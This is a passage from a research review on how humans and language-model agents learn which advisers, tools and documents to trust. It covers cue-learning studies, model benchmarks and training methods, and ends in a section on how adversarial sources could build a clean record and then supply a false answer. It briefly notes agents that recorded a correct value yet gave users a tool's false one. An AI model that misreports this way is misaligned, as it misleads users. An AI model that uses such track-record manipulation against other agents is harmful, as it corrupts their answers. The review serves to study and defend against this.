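*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) combined results from 78 papers, with 259 sets of conditions and almost 320,000 judgments. On average, achievement was 0.55, matching was 0.81, consistency was 0.80 and the predictability of the truth was 0.79. Replacing each person with a formula that always used that person's own weights would have raised average achievement to about 0.64. The published version (2008) covers a slightly different set of 249 conditions from 86 papers.

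People found the right weights about as well when the answer was hard to predict as when it was easy. The number of cues mattered more, with average matching at 0.88 for two or three cues and 0.71 for more than three. Achievement was highest (0.66) when all the cues deserved equal weight and lowest (0.51) when each cue deserved more weight than all the less important cues combined.

### What kind of feedback helps people learn?

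In the experiments that measured learning, achievement rose by an average of 0.18, or 44%, over about 100 trials. Karelaia and Hogarth found that telling people how the cues actually related to the answer helped them learn. They found no evidence that it helped to tell people the right answer after each trial or to show them how much weight they had given each cue.

One reason may be that a single outcome contains little information about the weights. If a bridge took two years longer than a person predicted, the person may have given length too little weight or depth too much, or the bridge may have been unusual. The finding comes from comparing separate experiments that differed in other ways, so it does not prove that outcomes are useless. The volunteers in the weather task learned from outcomes alone, so outcomes can be enough in simple tasks.

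An agent that learns whether each job succeeded has a harder task, because it has to infer from a series of outcomes what a developer could have told it about its tools in one sentence.

### When the cues are advisers

Most of this research used impersonal cues such as symptoms or test scores. Collins, Percy and colleagues used people as the cues in *Integrating Advice and Experience* (2011), so their experiments are the closest human counterpart to learning which sources to trust. They looked for two well-known effects in cue learning, blocking and highlighting.

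In blocking, people learn little about a new cue when a cue they already know predicts the same thing. In the first of the three studies, 45 students chose between two stocks on the advice of fictional advisers and found out after each choice which stock did better. They first learned that adviser A was always right. Then a new adviser, B, appeared alongside A, and both were always right. On other trials, two new advisers, C and D, appeared together and were also always right.

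In the test, B recommended one stock and either C or D recommended the other. B, C and D had identical records, so the Beta formula would rate them equally. The students followed C or D 66% of the time.

A standard explanation is that people learn from surprise. In the Rescorla–Wagner model, a classic theory of learning, each cue's weight changes in proportion to the gap between the outcome and the total prediction:

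change in weight = learning rate × (outcome − sum of the weights of the cues present)

A right answer counts as 1. Once A has a weight of 1, A and B together already predict the outcome perfectly, so there is no surprise and B's weight stays at zero. C and D both start at zero, so their success is a surprise. With a learning rate of 0.25, each gains 0.25 on the first trial and 0.125 on the second, and both weights approach 0.5.

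Highlighting is extra attention to a cue that overturns something the learner already knows. The students learned that advisers E and G were right when they appeared together. Later, a new adviser J contradicted E and was right each time. When J and G then disagreed, the students followed J 79% of the time, although G had been right on more trials and had never been wrong. A model in which learners shift their attention towards whatever corrected their mistake predicts this preference, but the Rescorla–Wagner model does not.

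### Why blocking disappeared

The other two studies mixed advice with direct evidence. In the second study, 117 students diagnosed invented diseases from symptoms and from the opinions of supposed earlier participants. In the third, 77 students guessed whether people were Democrats or Republicans from their political views and from other participants' guesses. Sometimes the students learned about an adviser before they saw a symptom or political view that agreed with the adviser, and sometimes they learned about the symptom or view first.

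The table shows how often students chose the answer that each effect predicts, where 50% means no effect. The figures for diseases were converted from a scale of −1 to 1.

| Task | Information | Blocking | Highlighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks | Advice only | 66% | 79% |
| Diseases | Advice and symptoms | about 48% | about 85% |
| Political parties | Advice and political views | 51% | 84% |

Highlighting remained strong, but blocking vanished. The students favoured the cues they had seen most often, so they had still learned the task. Collins and colleagues conclude that people treat agreement between two advisers as redundant, but agreement between an adviser and direct evidence as confirmation.

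People could have a good reason for blocking if they suspect copying. If B arrives after A and always agrees with A, B may be repeating A's advice, and then B's perfect record is no evidence of B's own knowledge. A symptom cannot copy an adviser, so suspicion of copying would also explain why blocking disappeared when the adviser came first. It doesn't explain as well why blocking also disappeared when the symptom came first, because an adviser could have based the diagnosis on that symptom.

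The comparison is also weaker than it looks because the advice-only study used a different task from the other two. No study had students learn the same task with and without direct evidence.

Blocking would matter for an agent with a trusted tool and a backup. If the backup agreed with the main tool on ten questions and both were right, an agent prone to blocking would learn little about the backup and would undervalue it when the main tool failed. Researchers could easily run the same experiment on a model by giving it B's and C's records and then having B and C disagree.

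### Which cues do models use without feedback?

Researchers have begun to apply the lens model to language models. Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment?*, had ten models decide 1,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights, each described by 45 yes-or-no features. They estimated the weight each model gave to each feature and compared these weights with the court's. Their measure of similarity is 1 when two sets of weights are in the same proportions, 0 when unrelated and −1 when opposite.

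The scores ranged from −0.21 for GPT-5.4-nano to 0.84 for GPT-5.4-mini. Models whose weights were closer to the court's reached the court's decision more often. The models received no feedback, so these weights came from training and the prompt.

Weller and Barkett then told the models which features the court treated as strong, moderate or weak evidence. GPT-5.4-nano's score rose to 0.70, and Claude Haiku 4.5's rose from −0.06 to 0.63. The models that already scored highest had little room to improve. Describing the cues directly could correct badly wrong weights, as it could with people.

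The same method largely failed on a bank's past credit decisions. Five models initially scored between −0.25 and 0.06, and none exceeded 0.21 after Weller and Barkett described the bank's weights. The models resisted using two factors the bank had weighed, applicants' sex and whether they were foreign workers, so inability may explain only part of the failure.

Showing a model how its own weights differed from the target could make it overcorrect. Grok 4.1 Fast had approved 37.5% of a balanced set of credit applicants. When told that it approved too few, it approved 99.5%. An agent told that it trusts a tool too much could overcorrect in the same way.

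### Four buttons, one of them biased

Learning about a source requires choosing what evidence to gather and working out what it means. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) scored these two skills separately in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*.

In the game, each of four buttons shows red or green when the player presses it. One button shows red 90% of the time and the other three show it 50% of the time. The player knows these probabilities but not which button is biased. After 2 to 15 presses, the player has to name the biased button. Up to three buttons are unavailable on each press, so the player can't always press the one they want.

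Bayes' rule shows why the colours are easy to misread. Each button starts with a 25% chance of being the biased one. If button A's first result is red, its chance rises to 37.5%. If it is green, the chance falls to 6%. After two reds and a green, A has shown red most of the time, but its chance is only 18%, lower than the 27% for a button the player has never pressed. The same arithmetic applies to a tool that is either 90% reliable or no better than a coin toss, so one failure outweighs two successes.

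The best strategy is to always press the available button that is most likely to be biased, then name the most likely button at the end. This finds the biased button in 67.8% of games. The 46 people who completed the experiment played 100 games each and found it in about 61%. GPT-5 mini, the best model, did about as well.

To separate the two skills, Guiomar and colleagues calculated how often each player would have succeeded with the same presses but a perfect interpretation of the colours. The drop from 67.8% to this figure is the loss from choosing evidence badly, and the further drop to the player's actual score is the loss from interpreting it badly.

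| Player | Lost by choosing evidence | Lost by interpreting it |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1.5 points | 5.8 points |
| Models with extended reasoning (average) | 5.1 points | 2.9 points |

People chose their presses almost perfectly but misread some of the results. The models interpreted results better, but every model lost more than people did through its choice of presses, and that difference was statistically clear in all but one case.

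Extended reasoning, in which a model writes at length before it answers, mainly improved how models interpreted evidence. Across eight models, it cut the loss from interpretation by 10.9 percentage points and the loss from choosing evidence by 3.0. It isn't clear that more reasoning before each button press would improve the choice of evidence, because one open model, gpt-oss-20b, already wrote more before choosing a button than before giving its final answer.

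Without extended reasoning, GPT-5 pressed buttons almost regardless of what it had seen. After 15 presses, the button it named as biased had, on average, a 52% chance of being the biased one, given the evidence. With extended reasoning, the average rose to 80%.

Among the models that did poorly, some gave too much weight to early results, others gave too much to recent ones, and several tended to press the same button again whatever it showed. In one game, the evidence switched from favouring button C to favouring button A around the eleventh press, although the biased button had not changed. At high reasoning effort, gpt-oss-20b switched to A, but at low effort it stayed with C. The low-effort error was therefore a failure to revise a belief rather than to detect a hidden shift.

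Most of the models were from 2025, and newer ones may choose evidence better. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol chose well in Chu and Huang's scenarios where learning about a partner was worth an immediate loss. The game also uses only one set of probabilities. With other probabilities, trying different buttons might be better than repeatedly pressing the most likely one.

### Models built to imitate people

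Guiomar and colleagues also tested Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on people's choices in psychology experiments. Centaur scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, no better than comparable Llama models without that training.

Centaur's developers fitted it to human choices, so even if it had matched people's scores, the match could have come from the fitting. It would not have shown that ordinary models learn from cues as people do. *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues, 2025) does not show this either. The study used a language model only to write thousands of realistic learning problems, then trained a separate network on them, and that network reproduced many patterns in human learning.

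### Combining a good cue with a poor one

A learner can also judge a cue by how noisy it looks, without a record of past successes. Research on perception offers a standard for this. When two unbiased cues have independent errors, the best weighted average gives each cue a weight proportional to 1/σ², where σ is the typical size of its error.

If one cue is typically off by 1 metre and another by 3 metres, the weights should be 0.9 and 0.1. The typical error of the average is then 0.95 metres, slightly better than the good cue alone. Equal weights would give an error of 1.58 metres, which is worse than ignoring the poor cue.

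Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025), in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, tested nine models on tasks such as estimating the straight-line distance between the ends of a winding path. The models received a description in text, a picture, or both. The models' errors with text alone and with pictures alone determined the ideal weight for each when both were available.

GPT-5 Mini was nearly perfect at the path task with text alone and much worse with pictures. It should have almost ignored the picture when it had both, but it gave the picture too much weight. Other models handled poor cues better. When Ma and colleagues blurred the pictures in a task that involved comparing the lengths of two lines, many models relied on them less. Llama-4 Maverick did better than the best weighted average of the two cues, which is possible because cues can be combined in other ways.

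These models had little or no chance to reason before answering, and nobody told them the right answers. The experiment therefore shows how models respond to a cue's visible quality, not whether they learn from its mistakes. South's wrong dates look as clear as its right ones, so an agent could not detect the wrong ones by how clear they look.

More recent models also tend to adjust too little. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) gave six models pictures and text that disagreed. As the reliability of the cues varied, the models changed how much weight they gave each cue in the right direction, but only 11% to 82% as much as an ideal observer would. Many answers just copied the text.

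Xie and Alanwar also found something like blocking in a robot control model. Every training image contained a visual tag identifying the task, but the model never learned to use the tag because the written instruction already identified the task. This happened while the model's weights were changing, so it does not show that a model would ignore a redundant source within an episode.

### Do models learn more from good news than bad?

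If a learner responds more strongly to successes than to failures, a bad source can keep its good name. Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024), in *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, found this pattern in Claude v1.3, a model now many generations old. The model made 96 choices between slot machines and saw what each chosen machine paid. Schubert and colleagues then fitted a learning rule with separate rates for pleasant and unpleasant surprises:

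new value = old value + learning rate × (outcome − old value)

The fitted rate was 0.87 when the outcome was better than expected and 0.10 when it was worse. People show the same bias in such tasks, but less strongly.

If the agent in the bridge example updated its estimates at these rates, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, it would overestimate both tools. In the long run, its estimate of North's reliability would average 0.99 instead of 0.90, and its estimate of South's would average 0.93 instead of 0.60. It would still rank the tools correctly on average. But if it checked only sources it believed to be less than 90% reliable, it would check South only after a run of failures had pulled that estimate below 0.90.

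The bias depended on who had made the choice. When the model also saw what the machine it had not chosen would have paid, it learned more from bad news about that machine. The bias disappeared when the prompt described someone else as playing. An agent might give too little weight to the failures of a tool it chose itself, yet judge the same failures fairly in a record of another agent's work. This is another reason described and experienced histories could have different effects.

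Schubert and colleagues also trained small networks to do well at these tasks, and the networks developed the same biases. The researchers suggest that the asymmetry may be a sensible way to earn rewards. The asymmetry could still be harmful when an agent needs an accurate estimate of reliability to decide whether to check an answer.

Part of the asymmetry could also come from a tendency to repeat the last choice, which would make a player look as if it ignores losses. The fitted rule had no separate term for repetition. Guiomar and colleagues included one in their analysis and found strong repetition in several of the weaker models.

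Later results are mixed. In Chen's escape game, trust recovered more slowly after a failure than it formed with a clean record, although Chen did not estimate separate learning rates. The strong bias towards good news in Claude v1.3 is therefore poor evidence about how a current agent would treat a failing tool.

### Which agent failures do the cue results explain?

None of these model experiments includes every part of the classic human task: several cues on every trial, the correct answer after each prediction, and cue weights that change over many trials. Agent tasks differ from it in other ways too.

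| Feature | Cue tasks | Agent tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Usually the right answer after every trial | Often none, or only a sign that something went wrong |
| Choice of source | The experimenter usually shows the cues; players choose in the four-button game | The agent usually chooses what to call or check |
| Prior beliefs | Weak, because many cues are neutral or invented | Often strong, from training and from tool descriptions |
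| Hidden shifts | Rare; validity usually stays fixed | Possible at any time, as when tools stop working in Ye's test |
| Number of trials | About 100 in human learning studies; 2 to 15 presses in the four-button game | From a single call to 90 turns in Ye's test |
| Sources with motives | None for symptoms or buttons; no stated motives for advisers | Possible, as with the saboteur in TASMAN |

The cue results are most useful for understanding agents that have the evidence but fail to use it. In Zhang and colleagues' record-swap test, some models could identify which source had the better record but hardly used that information in their choices. In the four-button game, the lack of extended reasoning mainly harmed interpretation, so reasoning might close some of the gap for the Qwen models, which answered without it. The lack of reasoning is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because a rule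 in the prompt also helped two of the Qwen models.

Another shared weakness is that the models choose evidence poorly. In Ye's test, GPT-5.5 kept calling tool groups that had failed for many turns, and the models in the four-button game pressed buttons that their own evidence had made unlikely. In both tests, the results supported a better conclusion than the models' next actions suggested, though some of GPT-5.5's extra calls may have been harmless hedging.

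The habit of repeating a choice resembles DeepSeek's return to tools that no longer worked, but the two may have different causes. A model may press the same button because it tends to repeat itself, whereas DeepSeek had a long record of success with the tools it returned to.

The cue results barely apply to silent failures, because a person in the weather task always finds out whether it rained. A model could weight cues perfectly and still trust South if it never learned that South's dates were wrong.

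Cue tasks also make attribution easier than in Chen's game, because they show what each cue predicted. But blocking and highlighting show that people can give the wrong amount of credit even when they can see every adviser's answer, so agents might make similar errors after correctly identifying a failure.

The cue results also don't explain why agents sometimes wrote down a correct value and then gave the user the tool's false one. Using cues inconsistently would produce scattered errors in both directions, but these agents erred systematically in favour of the tool. They may have believed they were supposed to report what the tool returned, which would fit that pattern better.

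A weight learned from past trials is also a poor guide to how reliable a source will be when it has something to gain. A card in the weather task predicts rain equally well however much depends on the forecast, but a hostile partner can answer honestly while little is at stake and lie when the decision matters. Collins and colleagues left the effect of advisers' motives to later research.

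## What makes agents better at learning whom to trust?

Some agents use evidence about their sources better when a prompt tells them how, as with the stay-or-switch prompt, the verification prompts and the guidance on trust scores. Developers can also control the order in which an agent sees the evidence, train the agent's weights, or have outside software keep the record. Most of these methods need feedback about which sources were right, and that is often the hardest part to supply.

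### What models learn when only the final answer counts

Zhou and colleagues first tested whether ordinary training teaches a model to use its peers' histories. They trained two 3-billion-parameter models by reinforcement learning, which changes a model's weights to make rewarded outputs more likely. Only correct final answers earned a reward. Before each question, the model saw how two peers had answered five earlier questions. One peer was always right and the other always wrong, in the history and on the current question.

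The trained models then took two tests. In the first, the role swap, the peer with the perfect history gave a wrong answer and the other peer gave the right one. In the second, both peers were wrong. The table shows the models' percentage of correct answers.

| Model and task | Peers show | Alone | Peers as in training | Roles swapped | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-3B, mathematics | Answers only | 64.9 | 73.0 | 62.2 | 5.4 |
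| Qwen 2.5-3B, mathematics | Reasoning too | 64.9 | 86.5 | 81.1 | 48.7 |
| Llama 3.2-3B, mathematics | Reasoning too | 37.8 | 86.5 | 83.8 | 32.4 |
| Qwen 2.5-3B, coding | Reasoning too | 63.5 | 86.5 | 89.2 | 32.4 |
| Llama 3.2-3B, coding | Reasoning too | 43.2 | 83.8 | 85.1 | 20.3 |

Swapping the roles made little difference when the peers showed their reasoning. The models probably did not solve the problems unaided, because their accuracy fell sharply when both peers were wrong. On mathematics, Qwen solved only 5.4% of the problems in that case, although a version trained without peers solved 64.9%.

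The models seem to have learned to pick the better of the two answers, which was a good strategy in training because one was always right. This strategy also made the history unnecessary. Similarly, people in the blocking experiments learned little about an adviser when another cue already predicted the outcome.

### Judging the peers before seeing the question

Epistemic Context Learning (ECL) prevents this shortcut by splitting the work into two stages. In the first, the model sees only the history and writes a profile of each peer, such as "Tom: 5/5 correct", so it has to judge the peers before it sees their answers to the new question. In the second, it sees the profiles, the new question and the peers' answers, but not the history.

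The history does not mark any answer as right or wrong, so the model has to judge the answers itself. ECL therefore tests noticing and attribution as well as revision. A model can do this without knowing every answer. If it can correctly answer 70% of the past questions, it should agree with a perfect peer on about 3.5 of the five, and with a peer that is always wrong on at most 1.5.

Zhou and colleagues also added a reward for the first stage. The model must end its profile by naming the most trustworthy peer, and it gets 1 point for the right name and 0 otherwise. A correct final answer still earns the second-stage reward. When peers gave only their answers, Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy on coding problems was 75.7% with ordinary training, 77.0% with two stages alone, and 89.2% with two stages and the naming reward.

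Without the separation, when the model saw everything at once, the same naming reward lowered its accuracy on those problems to 55.4%. The model could earn the reward by working out which current answer looked right and naming whoever gave it, without consulting the history.

### How much ECL helped

The main tests used four peers and multiple-choice questions. In the hardest version, all four peers came from the same model. One always argued for the right answer, and the other three argued persuasively for wrong ones. The table gives the percentage of 90 general-knowledge questions answered correctly when the peers' reasoning was visible. Only the two Qwen models had extra training.

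| Model | Alone | Peers, no history | ECL | ECL, roles swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-4B | 70.0 | 78.9 | 90.0 | 65.6 |
| Qwen 3-8B | 71.1 | 71.1 | 82.2 | 56.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 91.1 | 66.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 80.0 | 84.4 | 90.0 | 83.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.6 | 87.8 | 98.9 | 65.6 |

The history now mattered. In the last column, most models lost at least 24 percentage points when the trusted peer was suddenly wrong. GPT-5-mini lost 6.7, perhaps because it checked the trusted peer's answers more carefully.

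Much of this gain came from the two stages rather than the training. Without training, Qwen 3-4B also scored 90.0% and Qwen 3-8B 82.2%. Training helped more on difficult science questions, where it raised Qwen 3-4B from 57.5% to 70.0%. Smaller models were worse at grading the past answers to these questions. Even after training, the two Qwen models named the reliable peer only 40% to 53% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

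The experiment never gave the larger models the history and the question together in a single prompt, so the benefit of separating them is clear only for the small models. The science test also had only 40 questions, so each was worth 2.5 points. Results were mixed with ordinary peers, where one strong model worked alongside three weak ones. On the science questions, Gemini 3 Flash scored 92.5% without the history and 85.0% when it had to name the best peer first.

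### When no peer is consistently better

ECL assumes that some peers are consistently better than others, and in the adversarial tests the gap was as wide as possible. Real sources are usually closer in reliability. Suppose source North is right 90% of the time and source South 60%, and an agent checks five answers from each without error. North will have the better record only 79% of the time. Otherwise the two will tie or South will be ahead, so five answers from each are often too few to identify the more trustworthy source.

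The method also makes a model more dependent on the peer it has chosen. When every peer was wrong on the science questions, Gemini 3 Flash, seeing only the peers' answers, scored 72.5% without the history and 35.0% with ECL. Having the model work out its own answer first and include it in the second stage raised the score with ECL to 55.0%. Zhou and colleagues list sudden changes in peers' reliability as an open problem.

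### Why ignoring every outside signal is the wrong aim

A model can avoid being misled by ignoring all outside information, but then it gets no help from good sources. The better aim is to resist misleading information while still using good sources, which Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026) call selective trust in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*. Their benchmark, MIST, has 1,000 questions, each in four versions that differ only in the added information.

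One question is which of three packs has the lowest price per unit: 8 for $14, 3 for $6 or 24 for $36. It has four versions. The clean version has no added document. The misleading version adds a solutions document that marks the 3-pack as the answer, and the correct version adds one that marks the 24-pack, which is the right answer. In the irrelevant version, the document is a draft with no entry for this question. A model that ignored the document would do equally well on all four versions, so it would wrongly appear to have perfect judgment if the test included only the clean and misleading ones.

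The misleading signal lowered accuracy by an average of 17.1 percentage points across 23 models. Sun and colleagues also measured the share of questions that a model got right in the clean version but wrong in the misleading one. This harmful flip rate was 10.5% for GPT-5.5, 12.0% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 35.0% for Qwen3-4B.

How often a model flipped depended heavily on the signal's stated source. Qwen3-4B flipped 60.9% of the time for answer keys and 14.3% for a user's stated belief. GPT-5.5 flipped 25.5% of the time for retrieved documents and never for users' beliefs. Answer keys are usually right, so a flip does not always show poor judgment, but a model that can do the division in the pack question doesn't need to trust the key.

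### Training on matched pairs

Sun and colleagues then trained two small models with a method called SCOPE. For each question that a model answered correctly in the clean version but wrongly in the misleading one, they saved one correct response and the misled response. They attached this pair to all four versions of the question and weighted the versions equally.

The training itself is direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard method that makes one response more likely relative to another. For each pair, it reduces:

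loss = −log σ( β × (gain of correct response − gain of misled response) )

A response's gain is how much training has raised the logarithm of its probability. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. β sets how strongly the difference counts and is 0.1 here.

The table compares SCOPE with a prompt that warns outside information may be unreliable, and with DPO on the misleading versions alone. All figures are percentages.

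| Model and method | Harmful flips | Right, clean version | Right, correct signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, unchanged | 35.0 | 94.5 | 98.1 |
| Warning prompt | 18.3 | 92.8 | 96.5 |
| Misleading versions only | 19.1 | 91.7 | 95.4 |
| SCOPE | 16.3 | 95.0 | 98.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, unchanged | 31.5 | 69.5 | 78.5 |
| Warning prompt | 21.6 | 69.0 | 77.2 |
| Misleading versions only | 23.3 | 70.9 | 56.4 |
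| SCOPE | 20.6 | 72.0 | 80.0 |

SCOPE roughly halved Qwen's harmful flips and cut Llama's by about a third. Training only for resistance can teach a model to reject good information. Llama trained on misleading versions alone answered 70.9% of questions correctly without help, but only 56.4% when a document gave it the right answer.

The warning prompt achieved most of SCOPE's reduction in flips without training. However, it slightly lowered accuracy when the signal was correct, by 1.6 points for Qwen and 1.3 for Llama. SCOPE avoided this loss, but its training required questions with known answers and about three hours on eight GPUs.

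Each question in SCOPE stands alone and no source has a track record, so the training does not teach a model to track a source. It arguably doesn't teach a model to judge a signal either, because the preferred response is the same whatever the document says. It comes closer to teaching the model to work out the answer itself and keep it. The trained models still used good signals when they needed them, since a correct document raised Llama's accuracy by 8 points over the clean version.

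In the bridge example, a model trained this way might reject South's date of 1923 if it already knew that the bridge opened in 1932. If it didn't know, the training would give it no reason to prefer North, and rejecting South on question 3 would not make it more careful on question 16.

### Training agents to learn from their own attempts

To learn from one attempt to the next without changing its weights, a model may need training in which earlier attempts affect later rewards. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents LaMer, a method that trains agents this way. The agent gets up to three attempts at the same task. After each failed attempt, it writes a short reflection that it can read during the next attempt.

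Ordinary reinforcement learning treats attempts as independent, so an attempt that fails earns nothing even if it uncovers useful information. LaMer passes some of the later reward back:

credit = reward later in this attempt + 0.6 × reward in the next + 0.36 × reward in the one after

A failed first attempt that leads to success on the second earns 0.6 instead of zero. This encourages the agent to explore early and use what it finds.

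The table shows the percentage of tasks that Qwen3-4B completed within one attempt and within three, compared with the best ordinary training method. Sokoban is a puzzle about pushing boxes, MineSweeper is a game about finding hidden mines, and WebShop is a simulated online shop.

| Task | Ordinary training, one attempt | Ordinary training, three | LaMer, one attempt | LaMer, three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
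| Sokoban | 41.6 | 44.1 | 42.4 | 55.9 |
| MineSweeper | 52.0 | 55.1 | 44.1 | 74.4 |
| WebShop | 73.4 | 75.2 | 67.8 | 89.1 |

On MineSweeper and WebShop, agents trained with LaMer did worse than ordinarily trained agents on the first attempt but better by the second. LaMer training took about twice as long, because the agent must finish one attempt before starting the next. The advantage carried over to some new tasks. In a simulated household, the LaMer agent completed 81.0% of tasks of one kind it had never trained on, compared with 58.1% after ordinary training.

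The agent also did best when it kept only its reflections in context, completing 80.5% of MineSweeper tasks, compared with 69.5% when it kept only the full record of past attempts and 74.4% when it kept both. Short reflections may be easier to use than a long record, but an agent that keeps only its reflections can't correct them later.

None of these tasks tests trust in sources. The game or shop always gives accurate feedback, and the agent finds out after each attempt whether it succeeded. But the same form of reward could work for teaching agents which sources to trust. Developers could train an agent on many series of questions, change how reliable its tools are from one series to the next, and pass rewards from later questions back to earlier ones. The agent would then get credit for paying for an archive check on question 3 if the check led to better choices on questions 4 to 20.

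### Lessons that appear only when needed

An agent can also store what it has learned outside its context. *Sentry* does this with a monitor that runs alongside the agent and reads its last five steps. If an action is invalid, the monitor prompts the agent to correct it. If the agent is stuck in a loop or making unsupported claims, the monitor retrieves up to five lessons from past failures of the same type and adds them to the agent's instructions.

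Ten steps later, the monitor judges whether the agent has recovered, and it stores a new lesson only if it judges that the agent has. It receives no information about whether the whole task succeeded. Human reviewers agreed with 81.8% of its judgments about recovery. One stored lesson from the simulated shop is to change part of the query if the same search keeps returning irrelevant results.

The monitor raised Qwen3.5-9B's average score in the shop from 0.170 to 0.468 out of 1, and the share of software problems it fixed from 20% to 30%. Running the agent with the monitor took 1.54 times as many tokens as running it alone. To test whether the advice itself helped, the experimenters copied 200 runs at the moment the monitor detected a failure and gave advice in only one version of each. The agent recovered in 60.5% of the runs with advice and 33.5% of those without.

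Agents did better when they saw a few lessons at the right moment than when they saw every lesson all the time. With the same fixed set of lessons, the shop score was 0.364 when the agent saw them only after a failure and 0.296 when they also stayed in its context throughout. One agent that always had recovery rules in its context found a suitable product but kept comparing alternatives and never bought it.

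These lessons are about the agent's own mistakes, so they don't identify which source to trust. The monitor also checks for visible trouble, and an agent that accepts a wrong date from South without question shows none. Reliability records probably need a different trigger. The best time to show South's record would be before the agent relies on South, or when South disagrees with North, because waiting for a failure would be too late.

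### Software that keeps score

Some systems keep explicit scores for tools and use them to decide which tool the agent gets. Chen and Liao (2026), in *RATED*, first select the ten tools whose descriptions best match a request. They then rank those ten by:

score = 0.75 × relevance + 0.15 × learned score + 0.10 × starting estimate

The starting estimate comes from the tool's catalogue entry, including where it is listed and how well its documentation describes it. The learned score depends on how the tool has performed on similar requests, with a bonus for tools that have little history. After each call, the software records 1 for a success or 0 for an error or timeout, and multiplies the tool's older results by 0.95, a forgetting factor like the one in the Beta model. This limits the tool's record to the equivalent of about 20 calls.

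In a simulation where 30% of the needed tools stopped working, feedback reduced how often RATED chose a broken tool from 19.4% to 2.9%. The retriever from an earlier system, ToolLLM, chose a broken tool 86.2% of the time, but comparing it with RATED overstates the effect of feedback because the two systems also match tools to requests differently.

A much simpler rule, banning any tool after a single error, avoided broken tools slightly better. It cut the rate to 1.9%, although the system then chose the right working tool a little less often (80.2% against 82.1%). The test favors permanent bans because the broken tools never recovered. RATED has a milder form of the same weakness. It updates a tool's record only when the software calls that tool, so an abandoned tool could keep its low score for a long time after being repaired.

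*AnyAct* (2026) combines a tool's recent success rate with its number of consecutive failures. The success rate measures steady performance, but a run of failures reveals a sudden breakdown sooner than the success rate does. The method doesn't penalize tools with too little history, so the agent still tries them.

*RSure-Agent* (2026), a system for analysing satellite and aerial images, keeps a separate score for each combination of tool and task type. It calculated these scores from 10,795 recorded calls, using the same kind of smoothing as the Beta formula. Separate scores are useful when a tool is good at one job and poor at another. However, the scores come from tests done in advance and stay fixed during a run, so they can't show that a tool has since broken.

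A more basic limit of the feedback in RATED is that it counts a wrong answer as a success if there is no error message. After 15 questions about bridges, North and South would both have 15 successes and an estimated reliability of 0.94, no matter how many of South's dates were wrong.

### What a ledger adds to a prompt

A useful ledger records whether answers were right, and it leaves unchecked answers out of the estimate. Suppose the agent has checked eight of its first 15 bridge questions against the archive, choosing them at random. Software could add these lines to its context before question 16:

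| Source, opening dates | Right | Wrong | Unchecked | Estimated reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 7 | 1 | 7 | 0.80 |
| South | 3 | 5 | 7 | 0.40 |

The tools now disagree again. If their errors are independent and rarely produce the same wrong date, North is right with probability 0.48/(0.48 + 0.08 + 0.12), or 0.71, where 0.12 is the probability that both are wrong. If the penalty is 10 for an error and 1 for a check, the agent should check North's date, because accepting it unchecked has an expected penalty of 2.9. If the penalty for an error is only 3, the agent should accept the date unchecked.

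All of this information was already in the agent's context, scattered among 30 search results and eight archive pages. The ledger handles the finding and counting, which software does more reliably than models. It also remains available when the system replaces old results with a summary. But the agent may not act on the numbers. In Zhang and colleagues' record-swap test, two of the Qwen models made much more use of a ledger when the prompt also gave them a rule for using it.

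An agent's choice of which answers to check can distort its ledger. Checking only questions where the tools disagree is sensible, but it makes both tools look less reliable than they are, because at most one can be right on each question. With true reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, North would be right on 78% of the checked questions and South on only 13%. The ledger would still rank the tools correctly, but the agent would trust South far too little when South was its only source. The agent could reduce this problem by recording why it made each check or by adding a few random checks.

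### Choosing between prompts, records and training

The methods differ most in the feedback they need.

| Method | What it changes | Feedback needed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning prompt | Instructions | None | Some loss of correct help |
| ECL (Zhou and colleagues) | Order of the evidence; weights, if trained | Peers' past answers; correct answers and the reliable peer's name for training | An extra model call; training on eight processors |
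| SCOPE (Sun and colleagues) | Weights | Correct answers during training | About three hours on eight processors |
| LaMer (Jiang and colleagues) | Weights and written reflections | Success or failure after each attempt | About twice the training time |
| Lessons on demand (*Sentry*) | Instructions after a failure | The monitor's own judgment of recovery | 54% more tokens |
| RATED (Chen and Liao) | Which tool the agent gets | Success or error after each call | Under a millisecond per choice |

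A prompt is the natural first step because developers can test it in minutes and remove it if it does harm. It works best when the agent has the evidence and only needs a rule for using it. Its effect varies between models, as the stay-or-switch prompt's did.

Training is better suited to teaching general skills, such as marking past answers, deciding when a check is worthwhile and using an existing record, than to storing facts about particular sources. South may be unreliable now but improve next week, and the model's weights will not change to reflect that. South's reliability belongs in a record that software can update after every check.

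## How can an agent that adjusts its trust be manipulated?

An adversary can manipulate an agent that adjusts its trust by influencing the track record the agent uses. In the bridge example, suppose South's operator wants the agent to report a false opening date for one bridge. The operator can try to make the false date look plausible whether or not the agent uses track records. If the agent does use them, the operator can also answer every other question correctly so that the agent believes South about that bridge.

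Counting successes and failures works for honest sources because their errors don't depend on who is asking or what is at stake, but an adversary can choose when to be wrong. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) recommends that designers assume the adversary knows the system's rules, including how much trust a given amount of good behaviour earns.

An agent can't rule out a patient adversary just because a source has a good record. Suppose 1% of sources are adversaries that answer perfectly until they betray the agent, and the rest are honest and right 90% of the time. An honest source has only a 12% chance of getting 20 answers right in a row, while an adversary is certain to do so. After 20 right answers, the chance that the source is an adversary therefore rises from 1% to almost 8%. The saboteur in TASMAN was easier to detect because it worked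 against the others from the first game.

### Ways to distort a track record

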